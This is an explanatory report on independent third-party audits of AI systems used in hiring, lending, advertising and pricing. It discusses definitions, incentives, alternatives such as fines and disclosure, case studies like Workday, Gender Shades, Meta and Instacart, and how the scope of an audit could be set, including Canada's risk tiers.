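# Independent audits of AI systems for social and economic harm

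## What a third-party audit of an AI system is

A third-party audit of an AI system is an examination of the system against stated criteria by people independent of both the company that makes it and the organisation that uses it. The practice is modelled on accounting, where outside auditors have checked company books on behalf of shareholders since the nineteenth century. This report covers audits of systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a benefit or a particular price.

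In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company that sells human-resources software. According to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026), Mobley claims that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening features and was rejected every time. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) describes one of those features, Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills listed in a CV with those in the job advertisement and gives the employer a grade of strong, good, fair or low.

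No court has ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions, and a judge will hear argument in March 2027 on whether applicants can sue as a class. But the case illustrates a general problem, which is that a rejected applicant normally cannot find out who tested a tool before an employer relied on it. If only the seller tested it, the applicant has to take the seller's word. The lawsuit has not established whether anyone other than Workday tested its tools.

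Under the proposal, companies that put AI systems on the market would have to let independent experts examine them for social and economic harm, and the companies' own assurances would not be enough. Social harm is damage to people's standing, rights or shared life, such as discrimination or exclusion. Economic harm is loss of income, work, credit, housing or money. The requirement would apply to medium-risk as well as high-risk systems.

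The provider, here Workday, is the company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The deployer, here the employer, is the organisation that uses the system on people. The distinction already matters in court. Strydom reports that the judge has allowed applicants to sue Workday as an agent of the employers for what its own AI does, but has excluded screening on criteria that an employer chose for itself.

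### Audits and the things people confuse with them

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) is a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington civil-liberties group. In it, Bogen complains that people use "audit", "evaluation" and "impact assessment" interchangeably. This causes practical problems because the terms lead people to expect different things.

"Evaluation" is the broadest term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any activity that measures, characterises or analyses a system or the organisation that runs it. Feeding ten thousand CVs into a matching tool and tabulating the grades it gives is an evaluation, no matter who does it or whether there is a pass mark.

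*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as a comparison between how a product behaves and clearly stated expectations of how it should behave. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) gives a more formal definition, in which an independent auditor evaluates a system to determine whether it meets the requirements of a normative framework, such as a law. The system must satisfy all of the audit's criteria, which are observable conditions definite enough for the auditor to give an unambiguous opinion on each.

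Impact assessments are looser than audits by design. They typically produce a ranked list of risks with reasons, usually written by the organisation under assessment. Lam and colleagues distinguish the two by their output, since an audit ends in a determination that outsiders can act on, while an impact assessment can end without a verdict. A law that requires impact assessments may therefore lead to useful internal reflection without anyone outside the organisation learning whether the system passed.

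Certification is what may come after an audit: a mark or document that records the outcome. An audit can do without it.

### Who counts as a third party

It is generally agreed that a first-party audit is a company's examination of its own product, but there is disagreement about how to classify an audit by an outside firm that the company hires.

Raji and colleagues report a convention in which a second-party audit is done by a contractual counterparty, or by someone that counterparty hires, as when a public body tests facial-recognition software it is about to buy. A third-party auditor is an ostensibly independent outsider engaged specifically to do the audit, and may be paid by the audited company. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) instead counts anyone under contract to the developer as second-party, including the big accounting firms, and reserves "third-party" for auditors with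 no contractual relationship at all. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) follows the same rule, so it classifies the yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act as second-party, because large online platforms commission and pay for them. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), the second party is a colleague from another team, a related organisation or a customer, and any independent outsider is a third party. Inioluwa Deborah Raji's own usage has varied. A year before *Outsider Oversight*, of which she is lead author, she made the absence of a contract part of the definition of "third-party" in a proposal that Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) sets out.

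The definition matters if a statute requires a "third-party audit" without defining the term. Under one reading the provider can choose and pay its own auditor, and under the other nearly all commercial auditors are excluded.

Raji and colleagues conclude that the particular arrangement matters more than the name, which seems right. Lam and colleagues count an audit as independent if the auditor has no contract with the audited company, or if the company pays the auditor under a contract with rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. From here on, "third-party audit" covers both cases, and the report always notes whether the audited company pays. An "uninvited audit" is one by researchers, journalists or civil-society groups who have no contract with the provider. Both papers note that such work does not conventionally count as auditing, because the investigators lack formal access.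 This report gives it a name anyway because it is important to the subject.

### One audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor sets out to examine a CV-matching tool of the Candidate Skills Match type.

Someone must first choose the system to audit, which can be difficult. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's account that the three features the plaintiffs challenge were built by two companies on different training data, and that each customer enables and configures them for itself. More than 11,500 organisations use the company's software. "Workday's AI" is therefore too vague a target for an audit. The auditor needs to specify a feature and a version, and decide whether the employer's settings are in scope. For this reason, Lam and colleagues begin with questionnaires and staff interviews.

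The audit then needs criteria. New York City's Local Law 144, whose rules on bias audits of hiring tools took effect in July 2023, requires at least a calculation of disparate impact, which compares how often the tool favours people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group. Lam and colleagues, who are all affiliated with the audit firm BABL AI and have carried out these audits for clients, considered this insufficient. They added criteria on whether a named person or body is accountable for bias and has the power to change the product, and on whether the company has done a proper risk assessment. Even the disparate impact calculation involves choices. For the matching tool, a favourable outcome could mean a "strong" grade, an interview or a job. These definitions could produce quite different results for the same tool, so the auditor has to ask the company to justify its choice.

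Bogen recommends setting the range of acceptable results before testing, and gives an example of a dispute that arose when the method was still unsettled. An outside monitor reviewing the lending company Upstart for fair lending reached an impasse with the company over how to decide whether an equally accurate but less discriminatory lending model existed. They disagreed about how to handle statistical uncertainty.

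An auditor may get black-box access, which shows only the system's inputs and outputs, or white-box access, which also shows its internal workings. With a hiring tool, much of the evidence is held by deployers, the employers who use it. In the Mobley case, the court refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, reasoning that the data belongs to the employers and Workday is not free to enter their accounts. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday also points out that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data obtained in the lawsuit contains no ages. This is a major gap, since more than 15,000 people have joined an age-discrimination claim in the case. A duty that bound only providers could leave an auditor without the necessary data too.

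Lam and colleagues distinguish direct assessment, where auditors run their own tests on the system, from indirect verification, where the company does the testing and the auditors check the evidence, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. They build their procedure on indirect verification, which is quicker when a company runs hundreds of algorithms. They also suggest that auditors who do the testing themselves may lack the distance to judge it impartially. The point about speed is fair, but the one about distance is harder to accept, at least for the present purpose. An auditor who verifies can reject a bad test but mostly sees the tests that the company thought to run, and people call in an outsider because they doubt the company's choices. Lam and colleagues themselves grant that direct assessment may guard better against rubber-stamping.

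The report should state whether the system met each criterion, the overall outcome, the auditor's formal opinion and what lay outside the audit's scope. The company may read a draft to correct factual errors. The version examined also matters, because providers update these systems and a finding about the spring release may not hold for the autumn one. Brundage and colleagues propose that findings state explicit conditions and lapse once those conditions no longer hold.

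The last stage is the response, which is the stage most likely to be missing. A provider can repair or withdraw the tool, a regulator can impose a penalty, and employers can buy something else, but it is also possible that nothing happens. Raji and colleagues warn that companies may ignore audit results or use them as advertising. They give the example of Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company that claimed perfect accuracy across all demographic groups under a civil-liberties organisation's test method while it faced legal action over how it had obtained its photos of faces. This is usually called audit washing, which means using a weak or narrow audit to make a system look sounder than anyone has shown it to be.

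### Who has asked for compulsory audits

According to Stanford HAI, Raji's 2021 proposal had three parts: a national incident reporting system to help decide what to audit first, an oversight board to certify auditors and set standards, and access to company data for certified auditors through a regulator.

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, advised federal agencies to require independent evaluations and regulatory inspections of high-risk AI systems "as needed". The advice, published in *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), was not binding. The document conceded that requiring audits of every high-risk system might not yet be feasible because the auditing industry was immature, and that any requirement might need a delayed start. It also argued that requiring audits would help the industry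 mature.

Such calls had multiplied by autumn 2026. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys state and federal legislation, executive actions and industry proposals in the United States. There are fewer actual obligations. New York's law requires audits of hiring tools, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to pay for yearly audits of themselves. The EU AI Act relies on conformity assessment, a check made before a system is marketed. Providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems will carry out this check themselves, and the Act's duties for those systems do not start until December 2027.

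Much of the new enthusiasm, moreover, is for a different kind of audit, one of advanced or general-purpose AI models. OpenAI has proposed that large developers of the most advanced models hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with safety requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) replied that OpenAI's blueprint reads like a list of obligations, several of which, including audits, depend on groundwork the blueprint doesn't describe. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises similar doubts about who would fund a proposed American body for examining such models, and whether its access would be guaranteed or left to each laboratory's discretion. In Europe, the think tank interface asks why general-purpose models should be exempt from outside assessment when syringes and boilers are not.

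### Auditing an application is not testing a frontier model

These proposals concern frontier models, which Brundage and colleagues define as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, such as for cyberattacks, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of models or user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company that builds the model, including its security practices and how its managers make safety decisions.

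An audit of the matching tool instead examines what the tool does to the people it grades. The tool may not contain a frontier model. Even if it does, a clean report on the laboratory that trained the model would not show whether the finished product marks down applicants over 40. Brundage and colleagues exclude companies that only deploy or integrate other people's systems, and they call for separate assessments of how systems act in particular high-risk settings. The two kinds of audit overlap somewhat, because Brundage and colleagues count biased outputs as unintended behaviour when they are serious enough to risk large-scale harm.

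They also claim that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if someone has audited the frontier model underneath. That seems too strong for the harms at issue here. An auditor with the grades and the applicants' ages can work out whether older people do worse without knowing how the underlying model was built. The claim is more plausible when the auditor wants to know why they do worse, or whether the result will still hold after the supplier next updates the model.

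## Why outside examination might find what providers miss

The case for outside examination of AI systems rests on four premises: the people a system harms are usually outside the contract between provider and deployer, the provider holds the evidence about how the system behaves, the provider gains from a favourable test result, and public regulators cannot inspect everything. If all four are true, some faults will stay hidden or unrepaired unless someone without a stake looks for them. But each premise has exceptions, and these affect which audits would be worth requiring.

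### Testing the premises

A CV-matching tool's mistakes harm rejected applicants, who can't put pressure on its supplier by switching to another, as a dissatisfied employer can. Raji and colleagues argue that companies' internal checks mostly follow the concerns of customers and regulators. They say, for example, that makers of policing software focus more on the police officers who use it than on the residents whose safety it affects.

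Employers have some reason to care about applicants because they are usually legally responsible for fair hiring, as Guha, Lawrence and colleagues point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2023). Sometimes the people at risk are the company's own customers. According to the Associated Press' *Instacart ends a program that tested how much shoppers would pay* (2025), the grocery-delivery company Instacart quoted some customers different prices for the same item from the same shop at the same time. They could have shopped elsewhere, but each saw only one price and had no reason to. It is probably more accurate to say that these harms show up only when someone compares many people, which no affected person can do alone.

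The claim that the provider holds the evidence is about half true. In the Mobley case, employers held much of it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, shows how widely the evidence can be spread. Women made up 51.5% of the people who registered with the agency and 49.8% of those hired, a gap that is not statistically significant. When the auditors followed people through each stage, they found five disparities that the overall figures had concealed. The ratio between the two sexes' shortlisting rates was 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs, where 1 would mean equal rates. These gaps came from the mix of vacancies, the keywords that staff chose, the software's filtering, manual shortlisting and the employers' own choices. A company that supplied only the filter would have seen little of this. But the auditors found the gaps by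 looking at the whole process, and an insider who did the same could have found them too.

Raji and colleagues illustrate the provider's interest in a good result with the dismissal of Google researchers who had criticised large language models, and with reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. But Twitter's in-house team confirmed a bias in the site's image-cropping tool after users noticed in 2020 that it tended to favour white faces. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) also points out that after a thorough pre-release audit, the company often corrects the faults before anyone outside hears of them. The public record therefore makes internal testing look worse than it is, by an unknown amount.

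Testers with no commercial interest can also fail to ask the right question. The US standards agency NIST had no facial-recognition product to sell, yet for years its regular tests of companies' products did not compare demographic groups. Raji and colleagues report that NIST began comparing them only after outside researchers drew attention to the problem. It found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

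Guha and colleagues judged that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, lacked the capacity to run a full-scale auditing programme for AI. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs were going into government. A regulator with few staff can still choose its targets. *Uncertainty in Compound Decisions* (2026) examines how a regulator might decide which employers to audit, using data from an earlier study that found substantial discrimination against Black job applicants. A standard statistical rule selected 35 firms, but the data supported real confidence about only 17 of them. Targeting helps, but a regulator following this rule would still send many of its inspectors to firms that may not belong on the list.

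### An invented example

Suppose a provider discovers that its matching tool marks down applicants over 40. In this invented example, fixing the fault costs $200,000, and the fine is $2 million if a regulator learns of it. If the chance of detection is 5%, the expected fine is 5% of $2 million, or $100,000, so a provider that cares only about money does nothing. If a compulsory audit raises the chance to 60%, the expected fine rises to $1.2 million and the provider fixes the fault.

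The decision changes at 10%, where the expected fine equals the cost of the repair. A fairly mediocre audit could therefore be enough, if the auditor tests for age at all and the result reaches someone who can impose a fine. The provider's calculation leaves out the wages that older applicants lose.

Other policies can change the same sum:

| Policy | Calculation | Expected cost of leaving the fault | Does the provider fix it? |
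|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5% × $2m | $100,000 | No |
| Compulsory audit | 60% × $2m | $1.2m | Yes |
| Larger fine | 5% × $5m | $250,000 | Yes |
| Public inspection of one provider in five, with a 60% chance of finding the fault | 12% × $2m | $240,000 | Yes |
| Starting case plus a 5% chance of paying $5,000 each to 1,000 applicants | 5% × $2m + 5% × $5m | $350,000 | Yes |
| Starting case plus a 1% chance of paying the same damages | 5% × $2m + 1% × $5m | $150,000 | No |

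So the incentive argument is an argument for raising the expected cost of a fault, and audits are only one way to do that.

The table assumes that the provider already knows about the fault, but often it won't, because it never looked. Suppose the provider puts the chance of such a fault at one in ten, and a search certain to find it would cost $50,000. Searching, and repairing any fault found, then costs $70,000 on average. With a 60% chance of detection, not searching costs $120,000 on average, so the provider searches. With the $5 million fine and a 5% chance of detection, not searching costs only $25,000 on average, so the provider doesn't search. The larger fine is therefore enough to make the provider repair a fault it knows about, but not to make it look for one it doesn't. A fine above $14 million would do both, at least in theory. In an audit, the auditor searches whether or not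 the provider wants to.

### Fines, liability, inspection and disclosure

Raising fines costs the state almost nothing, but if detection stays rare, very large penalties fall on the few companies regulators happen to catch, and a small provider may be unable to pay. Applicants and employers also learn nothing about undetected systems.

Unlike an audit, liability compensates the people who were harmed. It also needs no new agency and costs nothing where no harm has occurred. But claims can be hard to prove. Under US law on disparate impact, an employer can defend a practice that disproportionately harms one group by showing that it serves a legitimate objective. The plaintiff must then prove that a less discriminatory way to achieve that objective existed. Guha and colleagues expect plaintiffs to struggle with this when the practice is an algorithm, since companies hold the data and can claim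 trade secrets. They suggest that an audit could shift some of the burden by making companies test and document the alternatives. On this view, audits and liability work better together because an audit produces evidence that plaintiffs could not otherwise get.

Public inspectors have the strongest claim to independence because they take no money from the companies they inspect. If governments had enough qualified inspectors, it would be hard to argue for private auditors instead. Raji and colleagues thought a fully public system was unlikely in the near term because of a lack of staff and expertise. They found that existing public schemes tend to inspect in response to a complaint or a risk score instead of covering everyone. Complaints can be a useful guide, and in one study of American nursing homes they predicted how the homes performed at later inspections. But people in low-income and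 minority areas complain less about some problems, and people cannot complain about a price or grade they don't know is unusual.

Mandatory disclosure is cheaper than any kind of examination, but the evidence that it works is mixed. Raji and colleagues cite one study in which publishing food-inspection results improved compliance with safety rules and others in which similar schemes had no effect. Restaurant grades across ten jurisdictions were inflated and inconsistent, and in one place grading drew inspectors away from more serious hazards. Companies can also partly control how visible a disclosure is. Since November 2025, New York has required companies to state clearly when they use personal data to affect prices. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* quotes the state's attorney general, Letitia James, as saying Instacart's notices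 were "buried on a page only accessible by clicking on fine print text". Shoppers who saw a prominent notice would still learn only that the practice exists, not whether it costs them money.

Guha and colleagues favour a different kind of disclosure, in which companies and users report harmful incidents to the government, as they do with the side effects of drugs. Setting this up would take relatively little technical capacity. Reporting would work for failures that somebody notices, so it would be a good way to choose audit targets but a poor substitute for audits of hiring or pricing, where harm can go unnoticed.

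### What happened when outsiders published

The best-known evidence concerns facial analysis. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an uninvited audit of software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The software came from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++. Buolamwini and Gebru tested it on a set of politicians' faces that was far better balanced by sex and skin colour than the usual test sets. They sent the results to the companies about seven weeks before naming them in public. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018, adding Amazon and Kairos, and published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

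All three original companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and Microsoft and Face++ after about 190. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 34.4 to 16.7 points at IBM, from 20.8 to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. Amazon and Kairos made no errors on lighter-skinned men, but Amazon misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos misclassified 22.5%.

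This suggests, but does not prove, that publication caused the repairs. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have been improving. But IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they released their updates, and the researchers had not shared their test images with any company. In the follow-up, Raji and Buolamwini measured a 17% error rate for IBM's software on darker-skinned women. IBM had reported 3.5% on its own replica of the test, counting only the cases in which its software was more than 99% confident.

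A more recent study examines a fix that followed earlier work by journalists, civil-rights groups and academics. In 2022, Meta settled with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in who saw housing ads. It agreed to run a system that adjusts bids in its ad auctions to keep the mix of race and sex in an ad's audience close to that of the people eligible to see it. Under the settlement, the mismatch is the share of an ad's showings that would have to move from one group to another. Meta proposed and pays the firm that checks compliance, with the department's consent. The firm recalculates the mismatch from totals that Meta supplies, and it runs no ads of its own.

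For *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) bought 36 pairs of identical ads at $20 each. They labelled one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which switched on Meta's system for reducing discrimination. In all 18 pairs used to study race, the racial mismatch exceeded 10% without the system and was below 10% with it. The result with the system on is weaker than it looks, because only Meta knows the true baseline and the researchers had to estimate it. They did so by averaging the ads on which the system was running, and those ads were bound to be fairly close to their own average.

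Their other findings depend less on that estimate. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads. When the researchers labelled a hair-product ad as housing, about 43–44% of its audience was Black. When they labelled it as employment or credit, the figure was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% with no label. This comparison used one ad and three audiences, so it needs repeating. Across all the pairs, the system also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% and raised the cost of reaching them by 12%. In four of six closer comparisons, both groups saw the ad less often, so the system achieved equality partly by showing the ad to fewer people. The paid reviewer could not have noticed the higher cost, because Meta sends it no cost data.

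Imana and colleagues also criticise the metric itself, because it counts the times an ad is shown rather than the people who see it. An ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would score as perfectly equal, and an auditor who only checked Meta's calculations would miss the problem.

Instacart is the clearest recent case of publication followed by a quick change, and it concerns economic harm. In *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative describes how it, Consumer Reports and the media organisation More Perfect Union had 437 shoppers in four cities simultaneously add the same items from the same store to their carts. About 74% of the items appeared at more than one price. Gardner and Gedye (2026) explain in a presentation of the same name that the shoppers were volunteers, many of them Consumer Reports members. This hardly affects the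 finding that prices differed, but it would matter for working out which kinds of people paid more.

The groups published on 9 December 2025. Thirteen days later Instacart ended the tests, and CBS News' *Instacart to end AI price tests for retailers following investigation* quotes the company as saying that retailers could no longer use its Eversight pricing software to run them. In between, members of Congress wrote letters and Reuters reported that the FTC was investigating, so publication was not the only pressure. Consumer Reports says Instacart still lets retailers and brands test different promotions and discounts on different customers. Calling this a fault that the provider missed is also a stretch, because Instacart was running the tests deliberately, without shoppers' knowledge.

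Publishing an audit doesn't always end the harm. Raji and colleagues note that repeated audits found Facebook still discriminating in job and housing ads after it had said it would stop. Successful audits also attract more attention than those companies ignored, so these cases show that outsiders can find real harms and sometimes help correct them, but they don't show how often this happens. The auditors in all these cases also chose their own targets and published freely, so a compulsory audit by a firm under contract may not produce the same results.

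### Whether anyone could run such a system

Guha and colleagues doubt that audits can do as much as legislators want. Without agreed criteria, auditors will interpret an instruction to check that a system "does not discriminate" in different ways. But if the instruction names a single measure of fairness, a system can satisfy that measure and still be unfair in other ways. Since some definitions of fairness are mathematically incompatible, aiming for the wrong one can make matters worse.

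Standards bodies could settle some of this, but slowly. American agencies began research on automated fingerprint matching in 1967, and full ten-finger collection at US airports and visa offices did not start until 2008. By the time a committee agrees on a standard for AI, the technology may have changed.

The essay raises equal doubts about the institutions. No US agency was well placed to carry out the audits or even to review large numbers of them, and private auditors whom companies choose and pay have obvious conflicts of interest. Skill is also a problem. Health inspectors who looked at identical conditions disagreed 60% of the time about whether to cite a major violation. Even in accounting, with its long history and detailed rules, the US board that oversees auditors expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected for 2022. If established professions have these problems,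 a new one could produce many unreliable reports.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) contains most of a reply to the later essay, although it came out first and the two share three authors, Inioluwa Deborah Raji, Colleen Honigsberg and Daniel Ho. Raji and colleagues surveyed audit schemes in finance, environmental protection, health care, food and other fields, and found that legislators can design most of the features that made schemes successful. In a randomised trial, training and peer review made the inspectors who had disagreed so often more accurate and consistent. Belgian auditors made fewer errors after their profession adopted more rule-based procedures. Oversight of American accounting firms improved audits partly by driving weaker auditors out of the market. Every scheme in the survey gave auditors some access to confidential information.

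Raji and colleagues recommend that auditors use narrower criteria. An auditor can test whether a platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act, but may never finish determining whether it is biased. They also point out that audits can lead to standards, as when *Gender Shades* informed an engineering standard for facial analysis. Waiting for complete standards before allowing any audits would therefore prevent one way standards develop.

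The two positions are closer than they first appear. Guha and colleagues conclude that third-party audits may be an effective way to check companies' claims without a large expansion of government, if rules limit conflicts of interest and a public body oversees the auditors. They think separate tools for hiring or credit are better suited to auditing than large platforms that run dozens of algorithms at once. Raji and colleagues concede that their evidence is selective and that the features they recommend may work only in combination. They also warn that an audit may be no different from a company checking its own work if the company picks and pays the auditor, sets the scope and faces few consequences.

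The institutional objections therefore look like reasons to build the oversight first and phase audits in. The objection about criteria is harder to answer, because training and accreditation cannot settle what counts as fair. Discrimination law gives auditors a starting point in hiring, but they have much less to go on in pricing. The Instacart investigators could show that shoppers saw different prices, but an auditor who had to pass or fail the system would have needed a rule about which differences are acceptable. The federal bill that Senator Ruben Gallego announced on the day the investigators published their findings would ban individual prices only where companies set them using personal data.

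## Which systems and which harms an audit would cover

Before an auditor starts work, a legislature has to decide which price differences are acceptable, which systems need an audit, whether the auditor examines a model, a finished product or one employer's use of it, which harms count and to whom, and how soon the audit must be repeated. These decisions constrain one another. Requiring audits of thousands of fairly harmless systems would leave auditors little time for each, but limiting audits to the most serious cases could miss a tool that overcharges a million people by a dollar each.

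### Where a medium-risk tier could begin

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which has applied to new systems since April 2020, requires about 97 federal institutions to get an expert review of some systems before launch. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. This includes a tool that filters CVs for interview and a chatbot that recommends a course of action to an official. It excludes spam filters and software that applies a plain legal rule, such as a minimum age of 18.

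A system stays in scope even if a human makes the final decision. Under a similar rule for private companies, Workday's point that it made none of the hiring decisions would not exempt a matching tool, because the tool gives a grade to the person who decides. The type of technology doesn't matter either, so a provider couldn't avoid an audit by arguing that its product is ordinary statistics and not AI.

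The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that departments fill in to sort their systems into four levels. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk questions cover, among other things, effects on rights, health and economic interests, how long those effects last and whether they can be reversed. A system's level depends on its score as a percentage of the maximum.

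| Level | Score | Typical effects | Outside experts required |
|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | Likely reversible and short-term | At least one |
| III: high | 51–75% | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | At least one |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | Irreversible and perpetual | At least two, with separate reports |

The descriptions of typical effects come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025 and, according to its *Progress on AI in government*, strengthened the rules on transparency, testing and the accountability of senior officials. The numbers of experts come from the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

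Level II roughly matches "medium-risk" in this report. A law that copied the Canadian scheme would require the same minimum number of reviewers for medium-risk and high-risk systems, so the boundary between Levels I and II matters most for outside review.

The review is fairly light. The department deploying the system chooses the reviewer and may pay them. The reviewer can be an academic, a researcher from a civil-society group, a commercial vendor or an official from another public body. The guide suggests allowing one to three months to check the questionnaire and supporting documents. Reviewers need not reproduce the system's results. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. The senior official responsible for the programme considers the findings, but the reviewer has no veto.

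The scoring rules make it possible to avoid even this. Suppose a system scores 48 of the 169 risk points, or 28%, which puts it at Level II. If the department also earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, the risk score is cut by 15%, to 40.8 points, or 24%. The system then drops to Level I and needs no outside expert. Reviewers are supposed to check the questionnaire, but nobody has to review the answers that put a system at Level I. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option if they don't know the answer to a question, so not knowing the answer to a risk question lowers the risk score.

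Departments must publish their completed questionnaires, which gives outsiders a chance to object. But a company with a product to sell would have more reason than a government department to understate risks in its answers. A law for private providers would probably need a regulator to check a sample of the low scores, or a list of uses, such as hiring and credit, that providers could not score below medium.

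Germany's Data Ethics Commission, which the federal government set up in 2018, proposed in October 2019 to regulate systems on a five-level scale based on their potential for harm. Systems with negligible potential for harm would face no special rules. Those with some potential would face requirements such as transparency, published risk assessments and audits. Systems with significant potential could need approval before launch, and those with serious potential could need continuous supervision through a live link to the regulator. The state would wholly or partly ban systems with an unacceptable potential for harm. DataEthics.eu reports that the commission also wanted a set of criteria for deciding where each system belongs.

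Audits therefore start at the second of the five German levels, much as expert review starts at the second of Canada's four. The German scheme also gives economic harm surprising prominence. The commission's example of a significant risk was a system that shows people different prices based on their profiles (Fortune, 2019). The EU AI Act does not list ordinary retail pricing as a high-risk use, and it has no medium tier that could cover it.

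A tier based only on how badly a system can hurt one person would still miss some large harms. If a pricing tool overcharges a million households by $1 a week, each loses $52 a year, which a refund could put right, but together they lose $52 million. The definition of medium risk should therefore depend on how many people a system affects as well as how much each could lose.

### Model, product or deployment

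Several products can use the same model, and thousands of customers can configure each product differently. Canada's directive ties its duty to the particular use, so it treats a system as new if a department extends it to a new group of clients or gives it to another department for a different service. This makes sense because a CV-screening tool that works well for office jobs may work badly for nursing jobs.

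But this rule is hard to apply to a commercial product. No auditing profession could separately audit every Workday customer's settings. Auditing the product is more efficient, and the provider can then fix a fault for every customer at once. However, the harm may arise outside the product, as the audit of Barcelona's employment agency showed.

A sensible compromise would be to audit the product under the settings customers commonly use, and then examine a random sample of deployments. The sample needn't be large. If one employer in 20 had settings that screened out older applicants, a random sample of 60 employers would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The duty to cooperate would have to apply to the sampled employers too.

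### Harm to a person and harm to an economy

A harm is traceable to one system if a different output would have changed what happened to a particular person. A refused loan, a lower wage or a higher price can be such a harm. An auditor can investigate these harms by changing one detail of an application and rerunning it, or by comparing how the system treats similar people.

Unemployment and market concentration are much harder to attribute. Suppose a matching tool allows each of 1,000 employers to cut two recruiters. An auditor could count 2,000 lost jobs, but the effect on unemployment would depend on things that can't be determined from the provider's records: whether the recruiters found other work, what the employers did with the savings, and whether a rival's tool would have led to the same cuts.

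There is still a case for asking a provider's auditor about such effects, because they may be larger than all the traceable harms combined. The provider also has useful information, such as how many firms in an industry use its product and what staff savings it promises them. Bogen argues that broad, open-ended inquiry can uncover problems nobody foresaw, and warns against giving it up for the sake of precision.

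The case against asking auditors about unemployment is that they would have no standard to compare the answer with. No law states how much unemployment one hiring tool may cause. A provider that received a bad finding might have no remedy except to stop selling the tool, and its customers could then buy a similar one elsewhere. The auditor would also need expertise in labour economics. The report would probably contain a few vague paragraphs about the future of work, which the provider could quote as evidence that the effect on jobs had been considered.

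These objections are convincing reasons for an auditor not to give a verdict, but the auditor could still collect facts, such as the number of customers, their share of each market and the kinds of work the system replaces, and send this information to a labour ministry or competition authority. A public body that receives such data from many providers can study the whole economy, which no single auditor can do.

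An ordinary audit could cover one effect of concentration, which is that employers using the same tool may all reject the same applicant. If 20 employers each had an 80% chance of rejecting an applicant and decided independently, the chance that all 20 would reject the applicant would be about 1%. If they all followed the same tool's grade, it would be 80%. The chance with real employers would be somewhere in between, since they would all be reading the same CV. Derek Mobley complained of this kind of repeated rejection, although no court has found that the software was the cause. No single employer could see such a pattern, but an auditor with data from many of the provider's customers could measure how often the tool gives the same person a low grade at different companies.

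### Which people

An audit that covers only the people a system has graded or priced leaves out anyone the system never reached. In the case of Meta's housing ads, people lost out because they didn't see the ad, so they would not appear in a list of applicants.

A law should name the groups that the auditor must compare, because otherwise the auditor will tend to compare whichever groups the company has data on. An auditor relying on the data obtained in the Mobley case, for example, would leave out age. The auditor also needs to test combinations of groups, because comparing results by sex and by skin colour separately would have hidden part of what *Gender Shades* found.

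Canada's directive protects individuals, businesses, federal employees and people outside the country. Its peer-review guide recommends involving members of affected groups where possible. They may know about harms that don't appear in the data, such as people giving up on an online form halfway through.

### Narrow criteria and broad ones

Bogen orders inquiries from exploratory to specific. In an exploratory inquiry into a matching tool, auditors would ask what could go wrong for anyone who uses it or is graded by it. In a structured inquiry, they would work through an agreed list of possible harms. In a focused one, they would study a single harm, such as age discrimination, by several methods. In a specific one, they might check whether the impact ratio for applicants over 40 falls below a fixed threshold.

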